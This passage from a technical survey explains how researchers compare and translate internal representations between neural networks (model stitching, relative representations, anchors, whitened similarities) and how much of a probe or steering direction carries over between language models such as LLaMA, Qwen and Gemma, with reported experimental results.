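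The same experiments suggest that a sender can raise the receiver's accuracy without being the better network. On images with matching colours, the colour-patch sender raised the digit receiver's accuracy from 97.8 to 99.9 per cent. With the roles reversed, the digit network raised the colour-patch network's accuracy from 68.6 to 98.5 per cent. If a rise in accuracy showed that the sender was better, each network would be better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent, so the stitching layer itself was contributing to accuracy.

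### Direct matching as a repair

Direct matching doesn't use labels, so it can't learn from them to pair red with "0". It also avoids the unusual activations that Balogh and Jelasity detected, at least in the stitches that work. They recommend it as a measure of similarity. To test it, they compared differences in direct-matching scores with differences in how accurately new linear probes could classify the activations. Across two architectures and three datasets, the rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98.

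It is less reliable for comparing layers across networks. For the transformers, its accuracy identified the corresponding layer only 11.9 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Shared cues in the images can also make its results misleading. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that indicated the class. A network trained this way was only slightly better than chance on ordinary images. But when they used images with the added pixels to stitch it into an ordinary classifier, even direct matching showed high similarity between the two in the deep layers.

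A close match also doesn't guarantee that the receiver will use the translated activations. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) fitted maps for three pairs of text-generating models. The translated activations matched their targets well above chance in all three pairs but affected the generated text in only one.

### Checking what each network ignores

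Athanasiadis and colleagues' solution, invariance-aware stitching, tests whether two networks ignore the same differences between inputs. It has three steps:

1. For each real training image, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for the real image.
2. Run the generated image through the receiver, and fit the stitch so that the stitched network reproduces the receiver's response.
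3. Test the stitched network on real images.

A sender might respond only to background colour. For a picture of a 3 on blue, the generated image might then be plain blue. The sender barely distinguishes the two images, but a receiver that relies on shape responds to them differently. The stitch therefore learns to reproduce the receiver's response to a plain blue image and performs poorly on real digits. If both networks rely on shape, the generated image should preserve enough of the 3 for the receiver to respond correctly.

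This largely corrected the earlier failure. The sender trained on added pixels had agreed closely with the receiver at deep layers under ordinary stitching, but its agreement quickly fell to chance under the new test. The researchers also fitted stitches with the correct labels instead of the receiver's responses, and those still worked, so the generated images weren't the problem.

In another experiment, neither network's training images contained the coloured pixels. Ordinary stitches still learned to use them, whichever way the researchers fitted the map. Invariance-aware stitching nearly eliminated this effect in many cases, but more of it remained in vision transformers when the stitch only had to match the receiver's final output.

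Earlier results from ordinary stitching suggested that robust networks, which are trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images, were similar to standard ones. Invariance-aware stitching showed clear differences between the two, and robust networks were more similar to one another than the networks in any other pairing.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard for checking these results, and they tested only image classifiers. The method may also be too strict for someone who only wants to transfer a readout. Two networks that differed only in their random seed agreed less than a network did with itself, even though both had learned from the same images. Some of that difference probably comes from their responses to noise-like images that they would never receive in practice.

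### Stitching as a measure of usable information

Almudévar and Ortega keep ordinary stitching but define more precisely what it measures. Their main proposition concerns usable conditional information, the label information that the receiver's upper half can use from its own activations but that no permitted map can supply from the sender's. This quantity equals the lowest loss that any permitted stitch can reach minus the receiver's own loss, or zero if that difference is negative.

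A perfect stitch in one direction therefore shows only that the sender has at least as much usable information about the label as the receiver. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that two networks can be called similar only if they stitch well in both directions, and they use the worse of the two results as the score. In their comparisons of image classifiers, many pairs stitched well in only one direction.

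The choice of permitted maps can reverse the result. If any map is allowed, an early layer always stitches into a later one of the same network, because the map can copy the layers between them. With simple maps, Hernandez and colleagues found that an early layer could not replace a late one, presumably because the stitching layer could not do the missing computation. A late layer did work in place of an early one.

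Stitching in both directions guards against mistaking a one-way result for similarity, but it doesn't reveal which cues the networks use. In Smith and colleagues' experiment with matching colours, stitching a network trained to name the background colour and ignore the digit into the shape-based network gave 99.9 per cent accuracy, and the reverse stitch gave 100 per cent. By Almudévar and Ortega's definition, which doesn't cover shape or colour, the two networks are similar with respect to that label. Almudévar and Ortega's scores also depend on how well each stitch is trained, and they tested only supervised vision models, comparing fully connected networks with each other and convolutional networks with each other.

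### Swapping part of the activity

An ordinary stitch replaces the receiver's whole activation vector. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) instead transfers only the part that affects behaviour and checks whether the receiver then behaves as expected.

The main example is a counting task. A small network reads between one and 20 symbols, then has to produce the same number of response symbols and stop. Suppose network A has read seven symbols and network B has read three. The method works as follows:

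1. Rotate each network's activation vector with its own orthogonal matrix, so that information about the count occupies a few chosen coordinates.
2. Replace those coordinates in B with A's, leaving B's other coordinates unchanged.
3. Rotate the result back into B's original coordinates and let B continue.
4. Count the swap as successful if B produces seven responses and stops.

Grant trains the matrices on swaps from A to B, from B to A and within each network, and reports the accuracy for the worst-performing direction. Training on swaps within a network favors coordinates that carry only information the network uses.

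For recurrent networks trained from different seeds, Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions to transfer the count, while ordinary stitching transferred it almost perfectly with a two-dimensional map. According to Grant, this is because ordinary stitching needs only one workable activation vector for each answer. It can build that vector from activity that has no effect on the sender's own behaviour, and it doesn't have to reproduce the normal variation in the receiver.

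Swapping hidden activations between recurrent networks and transformers mostly failed on this task, even though the activations were fairly similar by CKA, a standard similarity score. The recurrent networks carry a running count forward, whereas the transformers recompute it at each step, so changing the count in a transformer's activations at one step doesn't change its later behavior.

Model Alignment Search removes much of ordinary stitching's freedom to use irrelevant activity, but Grant notes that it isn't guaranteed to remove all of it. It can also produce unusual activations. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the normal activations for a class fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Adding a training term that pulls the combined vectors towards ones the network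 has produced reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The method would probably also rate Smith and colleagues' colour and shape networks as similar if the test images always paired each digit with its colour. Each network would give the label that came with the swapped activity, and the test would not show whether colour or shape had produced that label.

### What a successful stitch does establish

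A successful stitch shows that, on the inputs tested, the sender's activations differ between the cases that matter for the task, and that a simple map can convert those differences into a form the receiver can use. Smith and colleagues call the stitch and the receiver together a "complex but fixed probe" of the sender.

A successful stitch is stronger evidence when the task requires finer distinctions. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two networks are similar with respect to a detailed task, they are also similar with respect to any coarser task whose answers follow from it. The reverse doesn't hold. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, and similarity scores were almost always at least as high for the groups as for the classes.

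A stitch tested on ten labels is therefore fairly weak evidence, because it only has to place ten clusters correctly. Transcribing speech requires much more, so Kielian and colleagues' successful link between a speech encoder and a language model is harder to explain as the correct placement of a few clusters. Stitching world models is also a demanding test, because each prediction feeds into the next and small errors accumulate. At the extreme, if we could reconstruct the input as completely from one network's activations as from the other's, the two networks would hold the same information about it.

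A failed stitch is also informative, but only if researchers can rule out poor training of the map. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching useful for showing that two networks differ, because it is so lenient that failure is evidence of a difference. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, since a failure may mean only that training missed a map that would have worked. The self-stitching control that Mai and colleagues used can help expose poor training.

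Success with one readout also doesn't mean that others will work on the same translated activations. Suppose someone fitted a probe on the greyscale digit recogniser to detect closed loops, which appear in a 0 but not in a 1. The stitch from colour patches maps red patches to activations that the recogniser classifies as 0. The probe could then give a red patch a high score, although the patch contains no shape.

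## How do relative representations work without a trained map?

Training a stitching layer can create a correspondence that two networks did not have before. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022), Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't train such a layer. The method describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and a readout uses that description in place of the activation vector.

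### Describing an input by its anchors

The method has three steps:

1. Choose the anchors and run them through each network.
2. For a new input, compute the cosine similarity between its activation vector and each anchor's activation vector in the same network.
3. List the similarities in a fixed order. The list is the input's relative representation.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 cosine similarities, however many units the network has. The list is one row of a representational similarity matrix that has columns only for the anchors.

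Suppose network A places two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new input at (3, 4). The input's vector has length 5, so its similarities to the anchors are 3/5 and 4/5, and its relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). Network B's activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees, which puts the anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input at (−4, 3). The similarities are again 0.6 and 0.8. The relative representations match without anyone working out the rotation, because the anchors rotate with the input.

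Reflections and uniform scaling also leave the list unchanged, but uneven stretching changes it. If a third network doubles A's first axis, the anchors lie at (2, 0) and (0, 1), the input lies at (6, 4), and the list becomes about (0.83, 0.55).

Shifting all of a network's activations also changes the relative representation, because cosine similarity measures angles from the origin. Adding (1, 1) to every vector in A moves the anchors to (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the input to (4, 5), which changes the input's relative representation to about (0.91, 0.98). Subtracting each network's average activation vector first cancels the shift, because the average moves by the same amount. Moschella and colleagues skipped this step, reasoning that normalisation inside most networks already keeps activations roughly centred.

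The list also omits the length of the activation vector, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) produce the same list. If there are too few anchors, it loses information about direction too. For example, with only the anchor (1, 0), the points (3, 4) and (3, −4) both become 0.6.

### What "zero-shot" means

The transfer is called zero-shot because nobody fits a map between networks or adjusts the readout for the new network. It still has two requirements.

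First, both networks must process corresponding anchors, which can be the same images or matched items such as a sentence and its translation. Like the film in hyperalignment, the anchors are paired examples, but the method uses them as reference points rather than as data for fitting a map.

Second, someone must have trained the readout on relative representations. An existing classifier or probe has one weight per unit, so it can't take a list with one number per anchor. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) points out that every readout therefore needs training from scratch at least once. On simple tasks, relative representations lower accuracy only slightly. When Moschella and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without them, the relative versions scored at most 0.15 points lower on three ten-class datasets and 2.2 points lower on CIFAR-100 (66.7 against 68.9).

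In return, each network can be converted without access to the others, and one readout can serve them all. Maiorca notes in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) that the number of conversions grows only in proportion to the number of networks, as it does with a common space.

### Matching words between two vocabularies

Moschella and colleagues first tested FastText and Word2Vec, two systems that were trained on different text and give each English word a vector of 300 numbers. The researchers chose 300 anchors at random from about 20,000 words that both systems include. They then took a word's vector from one system and ranked the other system's words by similarity to it.

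The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the same word comes first, one half if it comes second, and so on. With the original vectors the score was 0.00 in both directions. With relative representations it was 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec and 0.98 from Word2Vec to FastText.

The finer structure matched less well. The researchers compared each word's ten nearest neighbours in the two systems, dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct words across both lists. The averages were 0.34 and 0.39, or roughly five shared neighbours out of ten. These figures are average overlaps, as Maiorca's later account makes clear, although the original paper described them as the share of exact matches.

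In the same test on two vision transformers, ViT-base and ViT-small, the models' relative representations of the same CIFAR-10 image had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with 500 anchors. This was higher than the 0.86 for words, but the mean reciprocal rank was only 0.27 to 0.30. The representations of different images must have been almost as similar, so an average of 0.97 is weak evidence that the models agree on any particular image.

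### Moving a text classifier

Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on one language model's relative representations and ran it on another's. They used four pretrained models: two versions of BERT, plus ELECTRA and RoBERTa. All four produce vectors of 768 numbers, so the researchers could also train a classifier on one model's original vectors and run it directly on another's.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's items that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. Retention compares the score after transfer with the score for relative representations without stitching, taking the untranslated score as the chance level.

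| Task | Classes | Untranslated | Relative, transferred | Relative, unstitched | Ordinary, unstitched | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 6 | 21.5 | 75.9 | 88.1 | 91.7 | 82 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry (DBpedia) | 14 | 7.0 | 80.5 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 81 |
| Good or bad review (Amazon) | 2 | 49.6 | 72.4 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 64 |
| Star rating of a review (Amazon) | 5 | 19.0 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 48 |

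The untranslated classifiers were close to guessing on every task, so having vectors of the same length doesn't make two models compatible. Relative representations recovered much of the lost performance but left a gap of 12 to 17 points. Switching a good ordinary classifier to relative coordinates also loses some performance, and counting that loss reduces retention on TREC to 77 per cent. The DBpedia results have a standard deviation of 21 points, so some transfers must have gone much worse than others.

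Another test used one language model each for English, Spanish, French and Japanese. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. An English classifier that judged reviews good or bad scored 82.8 on Spanish, 78.5 on French and 65.7 on Japanese. Taking 50 as chance, its margin above chance was 82, 80 and 51 per cent of the margin achieved by each language's own classifier.

Anchors from a different kind of text also worked. With matched sentences from Wikipedia in place of the reviews, the same classifier scored 78.5, 70.4 and 66.3. But untranslated scores on this two-class task varied widely, from 33 to 66 across the 12 pairs of different languages. On French reviews, an untranslated Japanese classifier scored higher than the one that used Wikipedia anchors, 66.5 against 63.9. A single untranslated score is therefore a poor estimate of chance on a two-class task.

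### Finer distinctions lose more

The image experiments used the same pair of models on tasks with different numbers of classes. A classifier trained on ViT-base's relative representations was tested on ViT-small's. The table compares its results with those of a classifier trained on ViT-small's own relative representations.

| Task | Classes | ViT-base classifier on ViT-base | ViT-base classifier on ViT-small | ViT-small's own classifier | Retention (%) |
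|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, broad groups | 20 | 91.9 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | 100 | 87.1 | 73.7 | 83.2 | 88 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78.9 | 48.3 | 76.4 | 63 |

The first two rows use the same photographs, so the drop from 95 to 88 per cent probably comes from the finer labels. ImageNet differs in other ways too, but its larger drop fits the same pattern. Angles in two networks agree only approximately, and a small error is more likely to put an image in the wrong class when the classes are numerous and close together. Transfer accuracy on ImageNet was still far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance.

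This pair has no untranslated score because ViT-small's vectors have 384 numbers and ViT-base's have 768. A third model, which combines a transformer with a ResNet, also has vectors of 768 numbers. An ordinary ViT-base classifier scored 0.07 on ImageNet when given that model's activations, and the relative version scored 44.7.

Moschella and colleagues also swapped halves between autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The stitched networks had an average reconstruction error of 100.6 without translation and 8.2 with relative representations. Unstitched networks averaged 2.8 with relative representations and 1.6 without them. Relative representations reduced the stitched networks' error by a factor of 5 to 35, depending on the dataset and type of autoencoder.

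### Choosing the anchors

With a frozen image model, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose steadily as Moschella and colleagues added anchors. When they trained the whole network on relative representations of a citation graph, more anchors did not always help, and training sometimes collapsed.

The researchers suspected that having too few anchors also hurt classifiers trained on RexNet, a convolutional network with 1,280 units and the only image model with more units than there were anchors. The CIFAR-100 scores support this, since RexNet's classifiers lost the most when moved. But the number of anchors can't be the whole explanation, because on ImageNet, ViT-base's classifiers did about as badly as RexNet's on average, even though ViT-base has fewer units than there were anchors.

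The choice of which examples to use as anchors usually matters less. For word vectors, choosing anchors at random worked about as well as methods designed to spread them out. Using the 1,000 most frequent words, after skipping the most common ones, worked worse. The mean reciprocal rank from FastText to Word2Vec fell to 0.84, from 0.94. Spreading the anchors out helped more with the two vision transformers, raising the score from 0.27–0.30 to 0.37–0.39.

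### Returning to ordinary coordinates

Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, removed the need for a specially trained readout. Their method converts the sender's activations to relative representations, then uses the receiver's anchors to convert these into ordinary activations for the receiver, which an existing classifier can take as input.

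In the two-unit example, A's input has the relative representation (0.6, 0.8), and B's anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The only vector whose dot products with those anchors are 0.6 and 0.8 is (−0.8, 0.6), which is B's own vector, (−4, 3), scaled to length 1.

Let X hold the sender's activations, and let A and B hold the two networks' anchors, one per row. Once the data are centred and each row is scaled to length 1, the relative representations are XAᵀ and the translated activations are XAᵀ(Bᵀ)⁻¹, with a pseudoinverse if Bᵀ has no inverse. If B's anchors are an exact rotation of A's, so that B = AQ, and A is invertible, then Aᵀ(Bᵀ)⁻¹ equals Q. The method therefore produces a linear map, but it computes the factors Aᵀ and (Bᵀ)⁻¹ separately, so the two networks need not be available at the same time.

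The original lengths of the activation vectors are lost, so the method rescales its output using the average length of the receiver's anchors. Maiorca and colleagues argue that classifiers still work after this rescaling because changing a vector's length mostly affects the classifier's confidence and rarely its predicted class. Tests on small classifiers with common activation functions supported this argument, as did rescaling the activations inside RoBERTa. A classifier built on cosine functions, which rise and fall repeatedly, worked well only near particular lengths.

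If two anchors point in nearly the same direction, inverting the anchor matrix turns small errors in the similarities into large errors in the output. The researchers therefore discarded anchors that were too close in angle to others, repeated the selection from different starting points and averaged the translations. A few well-separated anchors worked better than many similar ones.

They tested five image models and four language models, each with classifiers trained in the ordinary way. The table gives accuracy in per cent, again using the untranslated figure in place of chance accuracy.

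| Dataset | Untranslated | Translated | Own classifier | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 92 | 95 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100, broad groups | 5 | 72 | 88 | 81 |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | 1 | 62 | 82 | 75 |
| TREC | 22 | 73 | 87 | 78 |
| News articles (N24News) | 5 | 55 | 70 | 77 |

The gain is convenience, since the share of performance that survives is similar to before and again falls as the classes become finer.

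Maiorca and colleagues also translated sentence vectors from Spanish, French and Japanese models into an English model's coordinates. Translation raised the average cosine similarity to the English model's own vector for the same sentence from about 0 to 0.97. However, two different English sentences already had an average similarity of 0.93 in that model, which left only a small margin for telling the right sentence from a wrong one. A large component common to every vector, like the shift in the earlier example, would produce such high similarities.

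Other methods don't assume that angles agree across networks. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* uses a formula to calculate a direct map from paired examples, and allows maps that don't preserve angles. The next two methods keep the anchors but measure similarity differently.

### Measuring distance through the output

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, replace the angle between an input and an anchor with a distance measured in a network's output. They divide the straight line between the two activation vectors into short steps, pass the point at each step through the network's decoder (its upper half) and add up the changes in the output.

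Measuring distance in the decoder's output handles some of the distortions that defeat cosine similarity. If one network doubles its activations along an axis, its decoder must halve that axis's effect to give the same outputs, so the distance between outputs doesn't change. The method requires the two decoders to arrange their outputs in the same way, up to changes that preserve distance, but it no longer requires the angles between activations to match.

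The shortest route between two points, called a geodesic, may be curved and is slow to find. The straight line between them is at least as long. In small autoencoders, Yu and colleagues found that distances measured in eight steps along the straight line ranked pairs of images almost exactly as the true geodesic distances did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.99. They warn that the approximation can fail far from the training data.

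With only five anchors, the method matched enough images between two autoencoders trained from different seeds for the researchers to fit a linear map on the matches. The stitched networks then reconstructed images almost perfectly. Cosine similarity did much worse with the same five anchors.

Large image models come without a suitable decoder, so Yu and colleagues trained one on top of each model, either a classifier or a decoder that learned to tell individual training images apart. The table shows how well the same image could be found in another model (mean reciprocal rank), followed by the accuracy of transferred classifiers in per cent.

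| Test | Cosine | Distance through a classifier | Distance through an image identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the image, CIFAR-100 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Finding the image, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | 77.5 | 87.4 | 77.5 |
| Classification, ImageNet | 54.9 | 50.1 | 47.9 |
| Classification, street numbers (SVHN) | 38.4 | 59.0 | 41.6 |

The best decoder depends on the purpose. Distances measured through a classifier emphasise differences between classes and can lose differences between images of the same class. They also add label information to the coordinates before any transfer, an advantage that cosine similarity lacks. Even so, both new versions were less accurate than cosine similarity at classifying ImageNet images.

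The classification averages include each model paired with itself, which makes transfer look better than it was. Yu and colleagues give the accuracy for every pair on photographs of bird species. Pairs of different models averaged about 47 per cent with cosine similarity and 54 per cent with distances through a classifier, while models paired with themselves averaged 72 and 77 per cent. The share of accuracy kept in transfer therefore rose only from about 65 to 70 per cent, because much of the gain came from classifiers that were better even without transfer.

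### Learned anchors and whitened similarities

*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) changes both the anchors and the similarity measure. Each anchor is a weighted average of many paired examples, with the same weights in every network so that the anchors still correspond. Averaging reduces the effect of any example that one network represents oddly. The weights are trained to spread the anchors across the data and keep them from pointing in similar directions. An optional loss term brings the relative representations of several networks used in training closer together.

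The new similarity measure is the whitened inner product, which for an activation vector x and an anchor a equals (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ). Here μ is the network's average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary along each direction and how the units vary together. Subtracting μ removes shifts, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ cancels stretching. The measure also keeps information about length.

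Suppose network A's activations have mean zero and identity covariance. The whitened products of the activation (3, 4) with the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then 3 and 4. Doubling the first axis turns the activation into (6, 4) and the first anchor into (2, 0), and multiplies the variance along that axis by 4. The first product becomes 6 × 2 / 4, which is still 3, and the second stays at 4. The same cancellation happens for any invertible affine map.

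A covariance matrix estimated from limited data can be unstable, so Svendsen and colleagues blend it with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction, weighted at 15 per cent. The cancellation is then no longer exact. In the example, the products after doubling would be about 3.2 and 3.3 instead of 3 and 4, so strong stretching still distorts the coordinates.

They tested classifiers on a network they had not used to choose the anchor weights. The table gives F1 scores, with retention in brackets, for the version trained on several networks, using 300 anchors. The first two rows use the broad groups of CIFAR-100 and the third uses good and bad Amazon reviews.

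| Activations from | Classifier trained on | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened | Own ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | ViT-base | 75.3 (82) | 88.0 (97) | 90.3 |
| RexNet | ViT-small | 56.7 (67) | 78.6 (96) | 81.6 |
| French language model | English language model | 68.6 (43) | 92.0 (96) | 93.8 |

These are by far the highest retention figures for relative representations on such tasks, but part of the improvement comes from a weak baseline. Moschella and colleagues had scored 84.3 for the pair in the first row with random anchors and cosine similarity, using at least 768 anchors instead of 300. The gain over that score is about 4 points rather than 13.

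The two changes work best together. Whitened products with random anchors often did worse than cosine similarity, perhaps because random anchors near the average carry mostly noise. Learned anchors made little difference with cosine similarity.

The largest gains came from matching sentences between four small language models: two sizes of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma. Random anchors with cosine similarity found the right sentence less than 2 per cent of the time for 11 of the 12 ordered pairs of models, and 9.9 per cent of the time for the other. The new method succeeded 82 to 96 per cent of the time. The sentences came from templates, so ordinary text might give different results. The test also did not involve a readout.

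The improved method also needs more shared data than the original. On CIFAR-100, performance levelled off only when the learned anchors drew on 5,000 to 10,000 paired images, which is enough to fit a direct linear map between layers of a few hundred units. Svendsen and colleagues showed that better anchors and a better measure can close most of the gap to the ceiling. However, they compared their method only with random anchors and cosine similarity, so their results don't show whether relative representations beat a map fitted directly on the same pairs.

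## How much of a probe or steering direction survives between language models?

Stitching layers and relative representations translate whole activation vectors, but researchers who study language models often want to transfer only a probe or a steering direction between models. Within one model, they often use the same direction for both probing and steering. However, a translation that stretches some directions more than others changes probes and steering directions differently.

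### One translation, two rules

Suppose an affine map fitted on many texts predicts model B's activations from model A's as h_B ≈ Mh_A + b, where h_A and h_B are column vectors. Adding a steering direction v to h_A changes the prediction by Mv, because b cancels. A steering direction v in model A therefore translates to Mv in model B.

A probe w scores an activation in A by the product wᵀh_A. Estimating that score from an activation in B requires a map in the other direction, from B to A, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c. Substituting it gives wᵀNh_B plus a constant, so the transpose of N converts the probe on A into a probe on B with weights Nᵀw. The constant shifts every score equally and doesn't affect their order.

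For example, B might have the same activations as A except that the first coordinate is doubled. The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because a push of 1 along the first coordinate in A corresponds to a push of 2 in B. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because halving the first weight cancels the doubling. In A, the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) both score 7. In B they become (6, 4) and (8, 3), and the probe (0.5, 1) still gives 7 for both. Using (2, 1) as the probe would instead give 16 and 19, separating two activations that the original probe scores equally.

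The two rules give the same result when the map is orthogonal, because then N = Mᵀ, so neuroscientists who use strict hyperalignment to carry a decoder between people don't have to choose between them. Layers in different language models often have different widths, in which case M has no inverse and researchers fit N separately.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used both rules in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, but tested probes and steering directions on different pairs of models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred probes and steering directions between the same models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, and compared how much of each survived.

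### Why the best probe is not the best steering direction

A common steering direction is the mean difference, which is the average activation for texts with a concept minus the average for texts without it. A good probe also accounts for how much activations vary within each group. Suppose a concept raises two units by 1 each, but the second unit also fluctuates widely for unrelated reasons. A good probe gives the second unit little weight, but a steering direction should still raise both units, since that is the change the concept normally produces.

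Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions that runs from a probe fully corrected for this variation to the plain mean difference. They tested each direction for both probing and steering, on truthfulness and sentiment, in three models. The best direction for probing was always closer to the corrected end than the best direction for steering. The best probes detected these concepts much better than the mean difference did, but for truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect.

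The result for sentiment was less stable. The best probe at first steered about as well as the mean difference, but the researchers had fitted the directions on whole reviews and steered on short prompts. When they used the same texts for both, the effect of one direction near the probe end fell from 76–100 per cent of the mean difference's effect to 22–54 per cent. A fair test of transfer therefore has to transfer the probe and the steering direction separately, each by its own rule.

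### Three models from different families

Sadeghi and Becker used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, three models from different companies, all trained to follow instructions. They used one layer in each, a little before the middle. They fitted the maps by direct matching, with a penalty on large weights, on 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences. They did not use the texts about truthfulness or sentiment to fit the maps.

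The truthfulness probes had to distinguish true from false answers to questions that often attract false ones. The effect of truthfulness steering was the rise in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. The sentiment probes had to distinguish positive from negative reviews. The effect of sentiment steering was the rise in the odds of words such as "great" over words such as "terrible" after the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was".

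Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that changed a model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The table gives the retention of each transferred direction as a percentage.

| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
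| LLaMA → Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes transferred between language models kept 81 to 91 per cent of their performance, and transferred steering directions kept 44 to 93 per cent. The probe kept more of its performance than the steering direction in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

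The probe figures use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so the retention figures subtract 0.5 from both scores. The target models' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, where a probe can get much worse while its AUROC falls only a little.

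The measure d′ has no such ceiling. It is the distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within a group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. An AUROC of 0.97 then corresponds to a d′ of 2.66. A probe that loses a third of this d′ falls to 1.77, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.895, so it keeps 84 per cent of its AUROC above the chance level of 0.5.

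On the d′ scale, the carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent. They still did better than steering in all six comparisons for truthfulness, but in only three of the six for sentiment, so much of the apparent gap for sentiment comes from the choice of scale. The comparison is still inexact even with d′, because a steering effect and the separation between two groups of scores are different kinds of quantity.

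Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count retention of at least 80 per cent as strong and below 50 per cent as weak. Truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma showed strong transfer for the probe and weak transfer for steering, while sentiment from each of the other models to Qwen showed strong transfer for both. The other nine comparisons fitted none of the categories and were classed as inconclusive, mostly because steering retention fell between 50 and 80 per cent. Several of those nine still have a wide gap between probe and steering. But each model takes part in four of the six pairs, so a peculiarity of one model can affect most of the results. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the difference between probe and steering as a tendency in three models.

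### Is the map or the model responsible for the loss?

The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in activations on new neutral sentences, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Some of the steering loss may therefore come from poor maps rather than from a real difference between the models. Poor maps don't easily explain why steering usually lost more than probing, because both used the same maps. Steering may have lost more because a steering direction has to act on whatever the target model's later layers use, while a probe only has to put texts in the right order.

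The researchers checked the two rules by swapping them. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86 to 91 per cent of their performance under the probe rule, but between −10 and 17 per cent under the steering rule. Gemma's mean differences, when carried into the other models, had 62 to 81 per cent of the full steering effect under the steering rule and almost none under the probe rule.

Gemma is so sensitive to the choice because its mean difference is an unusually bad probe, with an AUROC of about 0.6 for both concepts. Most of that vector lies along directions that don't separate the groups. For the same reason, the sentiment mean differences carried into Gemma from LLaMA and Qwen had 72 and 70 per cent of the steering effect of Gemma's own, even though their cosine similarities with it were slightly negative. A carried direction can therefore steer the target model without resembling the direction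 found in the target model itself.

Sadeghi and Becker also carried the probes with an orthogonal map, for which the two rules agree. Retention was 80 to 95 per cent in ten of the 12 comparisons, about the same as before. In the other two, which carried sentiment probes into Gemma, it was 57 and 76 per cent. So a rotation was nearly enough to carry most of the probes. They did not test steering with this map.

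### Steering towards "I don't know"

For a third concept, Sadeghi and Becker had each model answer 4,000 trivia questions six times each and allowed it to reply "I don't know". They then fitted a probe and a mean difference to distinguish questions the model failed on all six attempts from those it answered correctly at least once. Steering along the mean difference made the models say "I don't know" more often, especially where they would otherwise have given a wrong answer that they did not repeat consistently.

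On these uncertain errors, LLaMA's own direction raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points, while the directions carried from Qwen and Gemma raised it by 13 and 14 points. Across all six pairs, carried directions kept between 30 and 79 per cent of the steering effect. Carried probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of their AUROC above chance, or 82 to 92 per cent on the d′ scale, so probes kept more than steering directions in every pair on either scale.

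This is the clearest evidence that probes transfer better, because the target models' own probes were further from the AUROC ceiling. But the concept differs slightly between models, because the labels depend on which questions a model can answer, and the models agreed only moderately on these. Models had declined to answer most of the questions labelled as failures, so the direction mainly separates questions a model will decline from questions it will get right.

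### Stitching a small model to a larger one

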